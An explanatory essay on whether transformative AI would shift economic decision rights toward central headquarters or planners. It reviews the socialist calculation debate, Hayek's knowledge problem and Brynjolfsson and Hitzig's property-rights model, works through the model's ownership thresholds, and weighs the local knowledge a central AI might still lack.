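# Would transformative AI centralize economic decisions, and when do local decisions stay better?

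## What makes an economic decision central or local, and why does knowledge matter?

Every economy splits its decisions between people on the spot and people at some center, such as a head office or a ministry. Economists describe this split in terms of decision rights, meaning the authority to choose how to use an asset, a budget or a worker's time. Centralization moves these rights from many local holders to one center. Local discretion is the freedom of a person or system on the spot to decide without the center's approval. For about a century economists have argued over how far centralization can go before decisions get worse. Much of the argument has been about who has knowledge and how hard it is to pass on. Artificial intelligence (AI) revives the question because it may make knowledge easier to pass on.

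Suppose a café must decide what to stock tomorrow. Its manager could decide, knowing that the school across the road has a holiday and that the regulars are tired of lentil soup. If the café belongs to a chain, headquarters could send a list that its analysts drew up from sales at every branch. A delivery platform, which is a separate company, could influence the order by choosing which dishes to promote. In a planned economy, a government agency could allot the café its flour and milk and set the price of its bread. The stock might be much the same in all four cases, but a different party holds the decision right in each, and each party knows different things when the order is due.

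### Firm, industry and economy

Centralization can happen at three levels, and an argument that holds at one may fail at another. Within a firm, authority is centralized when headquarters, rather than a café's manager, picks the soup. Within an industry, market concentration is the share of sales that goes to the largest firms. It rises when big chains drive out independent cafés, even if the chains let their managers pick the soup. In economy-wide planning, a public authority directs firms across the economy.

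In American retailing in the late twentieth century, two of these levels moved in opposite directions, while the country came no closer to a planned economy. The department-store chain J.C. Penney used to leave much of its buying to headquarters. In the 1980s it installed a satellite television link so that buyers in New York could show goods to store managers, who then chose stock to suit local taste (Jensen and Meckling, 1992, *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*). This moved authority down within the firm. Meanwhile, single-store businesses' share of US retail sales and jobs fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007, according to figures cited in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025). A smaller share for single stores does not necessarily mean a larger share for the largest few firms, but national big-box chains were spreading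 over the same years.

Franchising separates the levels in another way. A franchisee pays a fee to run an outlet and keeps the profit after paying a royalty. The franchisee can also sell the contract, often only to a buyer the franchiser approves. A brand can therefore take a large share of its market while many owner-managers keep some authority over their own shops.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek used "planning" to mean all decisions about how to allocate resources. He wrote that the dispute was over whether one authority should plan for the whole system or many separate people should plan in competition. He called monopoly a "halfway house" between the two.

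### The socialist calculation debate

That dispute was already 25 years old. After the First World War, the Viennese philosopher Otto Neurath proposed to continue wartime planning in peacetime, run the economy as one giant enterprise, and keep its accounts in physical quantities rather than money. Caldwell (1997) writes in *Hayek and Socialism* that this proposal provoked the economist Ludwig von Mises more than any other. Mises's reply opened what historians call the socialist calculation debate.

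Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, granted that a socialist state could keep money and let its citizens trade consumer goods. His objection concerned capital goods, the machines, materials and power stations used to make other things. As *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) sets out the argument, without private ownership of capital goods there is no market for them, and therefore no prices that reflect how scarce they are. Without those prices, nobody can calculate which uses are worth their cost. A planner can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but it is much harder to decide whether to harness a river for electricity or extend a coal mine. Each project uses steel, labor and time that could have served elsewhere, and these can't be combined into a single figure until each has a price.

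The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 and 1937, and Abba Lerner argued on the same side. Lange agreed that planners need prices but denied that those prices have to come from a market. In the scheme that Caldwell reconstructs, consumers and workers still choose freely in markets, while a Central Planning Board announces provisional prices for capital goods and other inputs. Managers of state firms take those prices as given and choose the cheapest combination of inputs and the most profitable level of output. The board then raises the price of anything in shortage, lowers the price of anything in surplus, and repeats the process. Lange expected the board to need fewer rounds than a market would, because it sees more of the economy than any single entrepreneur does.

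Lange's scheme is less centralized than the board's name suggests. The board has the right to set input prices, but the plant manager decides what to buy and how much to make. Economy-wide planning can therefore coexist with considerable discretion inside the plant.

Hayek first replied, in a 1940 review, by asking how often the board would change its prices. Lange had borrowed a model in which the economy settles at a resting point and stays there. Hayek objected that conditions in a real economy shift all the time, so the search for the right prices never ends. He also asked how managers would know the cheapest method of production, given that firms discover cheaper methods by competing with one another. Caldwell quotes Lange's last word on the subject, from 1967, that a computer could solve the equations in under a second. That speed answers the objection that there are too many equations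 to solve, but not the objection that nobody knows the numbers to put in them. Disputes over planning with AI still center on this difference between computing power and knowledge.

Opinion on who won the debate has shifted more than once. According to Boettke and colleagues, who side with Mises, many economists of the 1930s and 1940s thought Lange had settled the matter. In 1990 Robert Heilbroner, a prominent left-wing economist, conceded that Mises had been right, but since 2010 several scholars have challenged that verdict, some citing modern computing. The Soviet record is weaker evidence against Lange than it may seem. Soviet planners did set prices, 22 million of them according to a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay by Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist and fierce critic of planning. But they ran production by command and bureaucratic allocation, and did not let Lange's adjustable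 prices guide the managers.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

By 1945 Hayek had moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. He argued that the knowledge an economy needs to allocate resources is scattered among its members in fragments that often contradict each other, and that nobody can ever give all of it to one mind. Economists now call this the knowledge problem. Hayek was willing to leave scientific knowledge to a panel of experts, but he thought planners overlooked the humbler knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, an unused skill, or a surplus that could cover an interruption in supply. A shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers makes a living from such facts. The café manager's news about the school holiday is the same kind of fact.

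Hayek argued that statistics can't give central planners the local knowledge they need, because compiling them requires lumping together things that differ in place and quality. Jensen and Meckling give the example of adding up the empty space in all the steamers at sea. Even a correct total leaves out where each ship is and when it sails, which somebody with cargo to move needs to know.

The person on the spot has the opposite problem. A café manager knows the street but very little about the world's dairy farms. Hayek's answer was the price system, and his example was tin. If a mine closes or an industry finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Most users don't need to know the cause to economize. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive, so the users of those adjust too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though only a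 handful know why. Hayek admitted that the adjustment is never perfect and that it works less well when prices are rigid. Prices also provide only part of what the café manager needs to know. The price of milk helps the manager decide how sparingly to use it, but it doesn't show whether anyone will want soup tomorrow.

Hayek wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". If conditions stood still, a center could take its time collecting the facts, draw up one plan and keep to it. When conditions change, some of those facts are out of date before the plan goes out. He thought economists underrated how much change matters because they looked at national totals, which are steady, and missed the daily adjustments behind them, such as one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how fast circumstances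 change compared with how fast a center can learn of the changes and respond. Hayek measured neither speed, and relied on the everyday experience of managers as evidence for the pace of change.

### Knowledge that does not travel

Local knowledge can be hard to centralize for several reasons, which may require different technologies to overcome. One is that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, giving riding a bicycle and swimming as examples. The position of a half-empty ship is local knowledge but not tacit, since the captain can report it by radio. The captain's feel for the ship in a heavy swell is tacit as well as local. Caldwell finds both ideas in Hayek, who in later work contrasted "knowledge how" with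 "knowledge that".

Jensen and Meckling point to a further obstacle, which is that some facts are easy to state but nobody can tell beforehand that they will matter. In hindsight, it seems obvious that one sentence about the school holiday would have kept the soup from going to waste. But to be sure of sending that sentence in time, the manager would have had to report every oddity of the neighborhood each week, and most of those reports would have been useless. The work of transferring the useful fact therefore includes the work of sending all the others.

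Even if all this information reached headquarters, somebody there would have to process it. The American social scientist Herbert Simon used the term bounded rationality for the limits on how much information decision-makers can take in, store and work through. These limits constrain a center even when every fact is easy to state and every branch reports honestly. In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) distinguish between where information is held and where the decision is computed. In an election, millions of voters hold the preferences and a single commission counts the votes. In an idealized market, both the information and the computing are spread out, and most armies, companies and bureaucracies fall somewhere in between. Tacit knowledge makes it hard to move information to a center, and bounded rationality limits what the center can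 compute with the information it receives.

### Putting decisions and knowledge together

Jensen and Meckling turned these ideas into a rule for designing organizations. They call knowledge specific when it is hard to transfer and general when it is easy to transfer. Knowledge counts as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics textbook does not count as acquiring knowledge of physics. Their rule is that whoever has the right to make a decision should also have the knowledge relevant to it. An organization can move the decision to the knowledge, as when a café chain lets each manager order the food, or move the knowledge to the decision, as when the chain sends every till's sales data to headquarters and orders from there.

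Markets use sales to move decision rights to people with the relevant knowledge. Decision rights over a shop or a ship are alienable, meaning that their owner can transfer them, and people who know how to use an asset well tend to outbid those who don't. This process stops inside a firm, where a machine operator may run a machine but may not sell it and keep the money. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026), a paper on software organizations, separates Hayek's diagnosis, that knowledge is scattered and soon out of date, from the remedy of prices backed by competition and property rights. The diagnosis also applies inside a firm, but the remedy mostly does not, so managers have to assign decision rights deliberately.

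Delegation also creates costs because the people given authority have different aims from the firm's. Jensen and Meckling use the term agency costs for the expense of monitoring and rewarding these people, plus the losses that remain. Let *d* be the distance down the hierarchy from the chief executive to whoever decides, *I*(*d*) the cost of poor information and *A*(*d*) the agency costs. The best place for the decision right is where *I*(*d*) + *A*(*d*) is smallest. At that point −*I*′(*d*) = *A*′(*d*), so moving the decision slightly further down would reduce information costs by as much as it would raise agency costs. This point need not be near the bottom, since a finance chief knows more about the firm's debts than any store manager. Jensen and Meckling assumed the shapes of the two curves and did not estimate them for any firm.

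In Jensen and Meckling's framework, technology can either centralize or decentralize decisions. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields, a chain of cookie shops, used computers to send detailed sales information to headquarters, which sent back instructions by the day and even by the hour. J.C. Penney's satellite link decentralized decisions in the same decade. Jensen and Meckling attribute the difference to which knowledge became easier to send. At Mrs. Fields it was news of conditions in the shops, and at J.C. Penney it was the buyers' knowledge of the goods on offer. These two cases, both from the business press, show that either outcome is possible but not which is more common.

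Transformative AI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans do, at a scale that reshapes the economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who define it similarly, expect it to favor moving knowledge to the decision-maker. One reason is that AI can turn tacit knowledge into codified knowledge, which others can store, copy and use. An AI system that learns from sales records, video and transcripts may learn what a good manager does without the manager explaining it, and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can be sent to headquarters as a file. The other reason is that such a system could process far more reports than any human staff, which loosens Simon's limit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build a model of the firm on these two changes. Neither change guarantees that new facts arrive in time. Even a system that can do any cognitive task needs the information about the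 school holiday before the order goes in.

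## Why might transformative AI move decisions to the center?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask who should own a site such as a café, the person who runs it or the chain's headquarters. In their model, ownership matters because it changes how hard each side works to make the café succeed. They conclude that transformative AI strengthens the case for ownership by headquarters. The model builds on the property rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in two papers published in 1986 and 1990.

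### Why it matters who owns the ovens

No contract covers every decision. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) assign the decisions a contract leaves out to the owner of the asset involved, and they call this power a residual right of control. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns something that makes a second print run profitable. If the contract doesn't cover a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to do it. Grossman and Hart define a firm as the set of assets it owns, so an insurance agent who owns the client list is a separate business. Whatever their job title, an agent whose client list and other tools all belong to the insurer is in effect part of the insurer.

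The printer and the publisher will probably agree on the second run, since both can gain. But a printer who owns the press can threaten to refuse, and so gets more of the profit. Both sides foresee this bargaining when they decide how much to invest in working together, and a side that expects to give up much of the gain invests too little. Moving ownership from one side to the other strengthens the new owner's incentive to invest and weakens the other side's, which is why Grossman and Hart find that mergers have drawbacks as well as benefits. The buyer can't remove the drawbacks by promising to interfere only when it helps, because residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could list in advance, so no contract can hold the buyer to that promise.

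Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, give the example of a yacht whose chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef, the skipper and the tycoon must all agree before the skill can earn anything. An equal split would give the chef 80, which is less than the cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper's agreement isn't needed, because skippers are easy to replace. The chef then gets 120 and learns the cuisine. Hart and Moore conclude that an asset should belong to a person whom its other users cannot do without. They also conclude that assets which are useless apart, such as a yacht's hull and its galley, should have one owner, while assets that gain nothing from being together should have separate owners, since a common owner would be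 one more person to bargain with.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's basic model has a headquarters and two managers who each run one site. The three parties first agree on who owns the sites. Each then invests in ways that no contract can specify. A manager might learn about local tastes and suppliers, while headquarters improves its forecasts. Finally, the sites produce output and the three parties divide the surplus.

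They divide it by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of the extra value it adds by joining the others. The average covers all six orders in which the three could join, and what each party adds depends on who has already joined and which assets those people own. Hart and Moore use the same rule, though they think their main results need only a weaker condition, that people get less when they need more people's consent.

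A given manager arrives last in a third of the orders and second, after headquarters, in a sixth. In the remaining half, the manager arrives before headquarters and receives only what they could earn alone, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that two managers can do nothing jointly without headquarters.

Let *G* be the value that one more unit of the manager's investment creates when all three parties take part, and *v* the value it creates when the manager and headquarters have only that manager's site to work with. The coordination gain, λ ≥ 1, is the factor by which directing both sites together multiplies the value of investment. Local autonomy, α, is the share of *v*, between 0 and 1, that a manager who owns the site can obtain without headquarters.

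If headquarters owns both sites, it can offer the use of both to a manager who joins it, but a manager without headquarters has no site at all. The manager's reward for one more unit of investment is then

*G*/3 + λ*v*/6.

If each manager owns a site, headquarters and one manager have only one site between them, but the manager can fall back on running it alone. The reward becomes

*G*/3 + *v*/6 + α*v*/2.

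Central ownership gives the manager the larger reward when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the sites, so above this threshold all three parties invest more under central ownership. The extra investment raises the joint surplus because each party keeps only part of the value it creates and would otherwise invest too little (the paper's Proposition 1).

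With α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so joint direction would have to raise the value of investment by 60 percent. The threshold is 2.5 for managers who can obtain half the value without headquarters, and 4 for managers who don't need headquarters at all. If managers can do nothing alone, any coordination gain is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give two practical reasons to expect a coordination gain, meaning λ above 1. Connecting 100 sites through headquarters takes 100 links, while connecting them all directly to each other takes 9,900, counting each direction separately. Headquarters can also punish a site that breaks an agreement by cutting it off from the whole network, whereas the manager of one site can withhold only that site. The paper does not estimate λ or α for any business.

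### When the manager's knowledge cannot move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig bring in Hayek's knowledge problem by giving each manager a second asset, local knowledge. Brynjolfsson (1994), in *Information Assets, Technology and Organization*, had already added information to property rights theory as something people can own, like a machine. The 2025 model assumes that a site is worthless to anyone who lacks the local knowledge that goes with it. It also initially assumes that this knowledge is inalienable, so only the manager can hold it.

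Under these assumptions, headquarters and one manager may control two sites, but they know how to run only one, so the other adds nothing. Under central ownership, the manager's reward no longer includes the coordination gain and falls to *G*/3 + *v*/6. As an owner, the manager would still get the additional α*v*/2. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, since it can't use the sites without their managers. The joint surplus is therefore higher when the managers own the sites (Proposition 2). For example, a café manager who owns the ovens can profit from knowing local tastes even if talks with the franchiser break down, and so has more reason to learn them.

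Proposition 2 holds however large λ is, but only because a site in the model is worth nothing without its manager. Most real cafés can still sell coffee after the manager quits. If headquarters could earn even part of the usual value with a replacement, owning the sites would strengthen its incentives and bring back some of the coordination gain, and who should own the sites would again depend on the numbers. A weaker but safer conclusion is that the less a site is worth without its manager's knowledge, the stronger the case for letting the manager own it.

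### When AI codifies that knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe AI codifying tacit know-how, with examples that include systems that learn from experts' eye movements and from the sensor data of self-driving fleets. Software can also digitize and search paper archives and operating records. AI finds patterns that no person could have listed, as in fraud detection and protein structure prediction. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that, with machine learning and detailed sales data, Walmart's headquarters can now know more than a local shopkeeper about details like a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream.

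Once the knowledge is alienable, headquarters can own the site and the knowledge together. The pair then behaves like a site in the basic model, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Codification removes the obstacle that made local ownership best regardless of λ, but it does not by itself make central ownership better. With α = 0.2 and λ = 1.3, for instance, managers would still invest more as owners even if headquarters could acquire everything they know. Hitzig presented a simpler version, with one entrepreneur and one headquarters, at a September 2025 workshop. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's slides for that talk, the better owner of alienable knowledge also depends on what each side's investment is worth, jointly and alone.

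Codified knowledge can also move from headquarters to local sites. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local ownership may become feasible in new places if AI makes headquarters' know-how transferable. Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, focuses on this possibility. In the model, more transferable know-how at headquarters would mean a higher α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the two-site threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.8.

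The model also assumes that knowledge can be transferred at no cost as part of the initial deal, but real managers may not want to give it up. In *Why Not One Big Database?*, a paper on the ownership of company data, Van Alstyne, Brynjolfsson and Madnick quote a practitioner: "No technology has yet been invented to convince unwilling managers to share information." An AI system that learns from tills and cameras needs less cooperation from managers than a database they fill in themselves. But managers who expect to lose their bargaining position still have a reason to keep their best ideas from the system.

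### How much headquarters can process

To illustrate Simon's limit on processing, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information per second. They add that firms lose more time and accuracy whenever information passes between people. The AI models they cited in 2025 could already take in from several hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once. Other methods let models answer faster, look up relevant facts in very large datasets, and use computation only where it was most needed.

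With this limit added, the model has *N* sites, of which headquarters can process *K*. The coordination gain applies only to sites that headquarters both owns and processes. All managers have the same *v* and α.

The derivation follows the two-site case. With *N* managers, let Φ be the weight that the Shapley value gives to orders in which headquarters has already arrived but at least one other manager has not. It equals (*N* − 1)/(2(*N* + 1)). Leaving out the term for full cooperation, which is the same under both forms of ownership, the managers' rewards add up to *K*Φλ*v* when headquarters owns the sites. When the managers own them, the total is *N*(Φ + α/2)*v*. The total is larger under central ownership if

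λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

This is Proposition 3. For a chain of 100 sites it gives the following thresholds for λ.

| Sites headquarters can process | Threshold with α = 0.2 | Threshold with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 16.1 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Processing capacity has a much larger effect than local autonomy in these figures. A headquarters that can follow only ten sites would need an implausibly large coordination gain to justify owning all hundred, while one that can follow them all would need a gain of just over 20 percent. A small improvement in AI could also justify central ownership of all hundred sites at once. With λ = 2 and α = 0.2, the chain fails the test when headquarters can process 60 sites and passes it at 61.

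### Which conclusions survive weaker assumptions?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present these thresholds as sufficient conditions, so central ownership can also be better below them. Suppose, in the two-site model, that a unit of anyone's investment is worth 1 when headquarters works with one site and λ when it works with both, that investing *x* units costs *x*²/2, and that headquarters can produce nothing without a manager. With α = 0.2 and λ = 1.5, the condition in Proposition 1 fails because λ is below the threshold of 1.6. Yet central ownership raises the joint surplus from about 2.62 to 2.69. It reduces each manager's investment slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75, but raises headquarters' investment from 0.83 to 1.00. In this example, central ownership is better once λ reaches about 1.34. This is lower than 1.6 because headquarters' investment matters as much as a manager's. If it hardly mattered,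 the true dividing line would be close to 1.6.

With many sites and little capacity, the condition can instead favor central ownership too much, because Proposition 3 adds up the managers' incentives without accounting for how evenly they are spread. When headquarters owns 100 sites and can process ten, those ten managers have strong incentives, while the other ninety receive little more than a 1/101 share of what they add. Each extra unit of investment costs more than the last, so the same total investment produces less surplus when ten managers provide most of it. Unless headquarters' own stronger incentives make up the loss, a λ of 12 may not be enough to favor central ownership. This problem does not arise when headquarters can process every site.

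#### Cooperation without central ownership

The ban on deals between managers excludes much of what markets do. Two independent cafés can share a supplier or lend each other staff without permission. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not work out this case, but the two-site model can be extended to cover it. If two owner-managers could get the same coordination gain on whatever they can do without headquarters, the threshold would become (1 + 2α)/(1 − α). That raises it only from 1.6 to 1.75 when α = 0.2, but from 2.5 to 4 when α = 0.5. The model's conclusion is therefore fairly robust for managers who depend heavily on headquarters, but much less so for those who could do well without it.

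A more serious problem arises in the version with many sites. Suppose 60 owner-managers sign up with a headquarters, as franchisees do. Headquarters could then coordinate their 60 sites by agreement. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rule this out by allowing the coordination gain only under central ownership or when every party takes part. In the two-site model the exclusion has no effect, because the only group that includes headquarters but not every party has one manager and one site. In a chain of 100, groups that combine headquarters with several managers account for nearly all of the weight Φ.

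If those groups could also obtain the coordination gain, central ownership would strengthen a manager's position only when that manager faced headquarters with no other manager present. At full capacity the threshold would then be 1 + α*N*(*N* + 1)/2. For two sites this is still 1 + 3α, but for 100 sites with α = 0.2 it is 1,011. Headquarters' own investment might still make central ownership better overall, but the managers' incentives would strongly favor independent ownership. More processing capacity would also help headquarters coordinate independent owners, so the argument from capacity depends on whether coordination requires ownership or can work by agreement. Central ownership is probably better when agreements are hard to write or enforce. The case for it is much weaker where a franchise manual or a platform's terms of service can provide the coordination.

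#### Sites that differ

Applying the same λ to every site also hides the possibility of mixed ownership. Imagine a chain that can process all its 100 cafés, with a λ of 3 at 20 airport branches and 1.1 at 80 neighborhood branches. The average of 1.48 is well above the threshold of 1.2, which seems to favor central ownership of all 100, but the neighborhood managers would invest more as owners. The chain might do better to own the airport branches and franchise the rest, an option the model omits because it compares only complete centralization with complete decentralization. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the uniform λ a strong assumption and suggest treating it as a lower bound. Here the lower bound is 1.1, which is below the threshold and so doesn't show whether the chain should own the airport branches. With varied sites, growing capacity would probably shift ownership site by site, starting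 where joint direction is worth most.

#### Owning a site and running it

The model doesn't cover who makes daily decisions, such as what soup a café serves. Ownership changes how much people invest beforehand. Once the investments are made, the parties bargain their way to the best available plan whoever owns the ovens, so two cafés end up coordinated under either form of ownership. Hart and Moore acknowledge that their theory, in which an employer never has to tell an employee what to do, cannot explain why a firm delegates control or how it arranges its hierarchy. A headquarters could own every café in the chain and still give each manager full discretion over the menu. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction of less local managerial autonomy therefore requires a further assumption, that owners will use their rights to make the daily decisions themselves.

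Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *A Theory of Firm Scope*, report a common view that property rights theory describes owner-managed firms better than large companies. They propose a model that deals more directly with who decides. In it, some decisions can't be settled by contract even after the facts are known, so whoever owns a unit makes them. Two newspapers, for example, might together gain if one went upmarket and left the mass readership to the other. Separate owners tend to coordinate too little, because they ignore their effect on each other or because the gains fall mostly to one side. A single outside boss tends to coordinate too much, because he or she cares about total profit and gives too little weight to the job satisfaction of managers and workers. The coordination argument for central ownership still holds in this model, but coordination can now reduce job satisfaction, a loss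 that λ leaves out.

In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek model a firm whose division managers know their local conditions and can slant what they report. As coordination becomes more important, managers communicate better with each other and worse with headquarters, so leaving decisions to them can be best even when coordination is extremely important. An AI system that took its facts straight from the tills would weaken this result, since managers would no longer control what headquarters hears. *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (2015), by the same economists, qualifies Hayek's argument that local knowledge favors local decisions. It finds that a centralized firm can sometimes adapt better to local information even when its managers know more and their interests hardly conflict with the firm's. The two papers suggest that neither a need for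 coordination nor better local information is enough to determine who should make the daily decisions.

#### Capacity built from many copies

Proposition 3 treats headquarters as a single processor with capacity *K*. A headquarters that ran thousands of cafés might instead use many copies of an AI model, and its capacity would then depend on how well the copies worked together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) separates competence, which raises output per worker at any firm size, from coordination, which determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In its numerical example, output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, where *c* is the average coordination ability of the firm's members. That size is 6 when *c* = 0.75 and 34 when *c* = 0.95. Above *c* = 1, output per worker always rises with firm size.

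More competence alone does not change a firm's best size, so a model that was better than any person at running a café would not by itself justify a larger firm. Imas and colleagues think AI might eventually pass *c* = 1, because copies of a model can give each other their complete working state, whereas people pass on summaries that lose detail. But they also collect evidence that AI agents still coordinate poorly, including a finding that multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks across benchmark workflows. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown credited less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents. Processing capacity may therefore grow more slowly than we would expect from the abilities of individual models.

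In Imas and colleagues' scenario, firms first become smaller as human managers get more done with AI agents. Once coordination passes the threshold, production in large markets shifts suddenly to one giant AI firm, while niche markets can still support human firms. The giant later shrinks because it needs fewer agents to supply the market. They stress that this result follows from their assumptions and is not a forecast. But it does show that firms need not grow steadily as AI improves.

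#### From one firm to an industry or an economy

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also predict larger firms and more concentrated industries. Larger firms follow fairly directly if headquarters buys sites from their managers, but market concentration doesn't, because the model has only one headquarters and no competitors. Ten chains could each buy up independent cafés without any of them dominating the market. The model gives even less support for economy-wide planning. A public planner would have to coordinate firms in different industries without the market prices that the model's headquarters can presumably use, and the three propositions don't explain how.

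#### The authors' own conclusion

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local because AI may fail to capture some kinds of knowledge, signals take time to travel, and laws or public preferences may keep people in charge. But if machines come to transmit and process information orders of magnitude faster than today, and AI's abilities grow to match, they expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. They conclude that transformative AI implies "significantly more centralization of decision-making". The abstract on their chapter page uses the slightly more cautious "can shift", where the September 2025 paper used "shifts", to describe AI's effect on the best place for control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also don't expect the transition to be steady or necessarily short. Local decisions may become more valuable in periods of turbulence, innovation or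 uncertainty, when reacting quickly to local information matters more.

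## What local knowledge might a central AI still lack?

In August 2026 the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu went further than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, suggesting that AI could become "the handmaid of the socialist planned economy". INDEP, a network that promotes democratic planning, quotes him in its notice *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026).

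Sandbu had suggested that AI could go beyond prices by predicting what each person wants and what each producer can make at what cost. The economist Craig Pirrong disagrees in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a scornful post on the blog Streetwise Professor. He argues that even the vast data AI can gather are a small fraction of the information people use to make decisions. Shopping records might reveal which car someone would like, but not how that person weighs leisure against income, which may change from day to day. Factory workers learn from machines breaking and from finding better ways to use them, and much of what they learn stays in their heads.

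Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that planning with big data would spread. The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela replied that Lange and Lerner had proposed much the same thing in the 1930s, according to Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023). A University at Buffalo commentary suggests that AI systems will always lack the right information at the right time, but Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed planning to be impossible in principle.

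The benefit of better AI would depend on why the center lacks the knowledge. Some know-how may be hard to record, some facts do not exist until somebody acts, and some people hide what they know. Even a fully informed center would have to choose whose aims to serve.

### Skills that are hard to record

In September 2025 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig listed skills at which people still beat machines, such as folding laundry, buttoning a shirt, throwing a curveball and reading faces and voices. Two months later the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could fold laundry in real homes and make drinks on a professional espresso machine. A practised person may still do both more reliably, so the original claim may still hold, but folding laundry no longer looks like a lasting limit for robots.

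Driving is an older example. Polanyi thought that no schooling in theory could replace a driver's skill. Self-driving cars now perform well, as the Cosmos Institute essay *AI won’t fix central planning* concedes while otherwise defending markets. In slides posted by the World Bank, the economist Talamas expects "physical AI" to do manual work without anyone first writing the task down as rules, as AI already does with office work.

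The case for local discretion depends more on what people on the spot notice than on their physical skills. Those skills were never a strong reason to decide locally, since a hotel chain's headquarters can decide how many towels to wash without knowing how to fold one.

The Cosmos essay describes a local business owner asking a bank manager for more time to repay a loan. Something in the owner's posture and rhythm of speech makes the manager uneasy, though she couldn't list the cues. A model trained on video, audio and biometric data might learn to detect them, but the essay argues that somebody must first decide what to record, and that a dataset with the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan leaves out the handshake and the pauses. The manager also has a reputation at stake, and can probe further by choosing how to ask the next question.

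It is unclear how much this example shows. Records capture only some of what happens, but a manager also notices only some of it, and an AI system can ask follow-up questions too. The essay compares no actual lending decisions, so it doesn't show that uneasy managers are right more often than a model that works from the accounts. Access to information is a more lasting problem. A client may speak openly to a banker they have known for ten years but refuse to let anyone film the meeting, and more processing power won't change that.

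Other facts go unrecorded because nobody thinks to record them. A farmer knows that one corner of a field drains badly. A cheap moisture sensor would give headquarters the same information, but only if someone had thought to bury it there. In an example from Gogoll, a software developer knows that a cache keeps user data for 72 hours after deletion, but regards this as a technical trade-off and doesn't realize it matters for privacy. An AI that had read both the code and the privacy policy might notice the conflict.

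People on the spot seem to have an advantage in rare cases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research in which language models struggled to learn seldom-mentioned facts, and other work in which people kept an advantage on rare diagnoses. They also say that a toddler may recognize elephants after a couple of pictures, while AI systems typically need many. That contrast is out of date for large pretrained models, which can often learn a new category from a few examples given with the question.

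A center may know more about rare events than its local managers do. If a burst water main closes the street outside each café about once in ten years, many managers will never have dealt with one. But a chain of 1,000 cafés will have about 100 such closures a year, and its AI can learn from them all. Pooling data helps much less with facts unique to one place, such as one regular's odd taste in sandwiches, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people's remaining advantages to lie increasingly in such cases. Better AI considerably weakens the argument from skill, but much less where people refuse to be observed or the relevant fact occurs only once.

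### Facts that nobody has until somebody acts

A bank manager's unease and a badly drained field exist before anyone looks for them, but Hayek argued that other facts would stay unknown without competition. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), he compared economic competition to a race, which nobody would hold if they knew the winner in advance. Textbook theory starts from a given list of scarce goods, but competition has to reveal which goods are scarce, and even which things are goods. Hayek also doubted that people could report their abilities to a government agency, because much of what they know is how to spot opportunities, which they can do only when prices show what others want and how urgently.

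Hayek accepted that an economy could produce more than the market does if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were available at one central point to enter into a computer. He considered this an unfair standard for the market because no known method can meet it. He also admitted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts, since the tester would have to know those facts already. The only available test is to compare societies that use competition with those that don't, and Hayek thought history emphatically showed that competitive societies do better. But these societies differ in many other ways too, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of their success comes from discovery.

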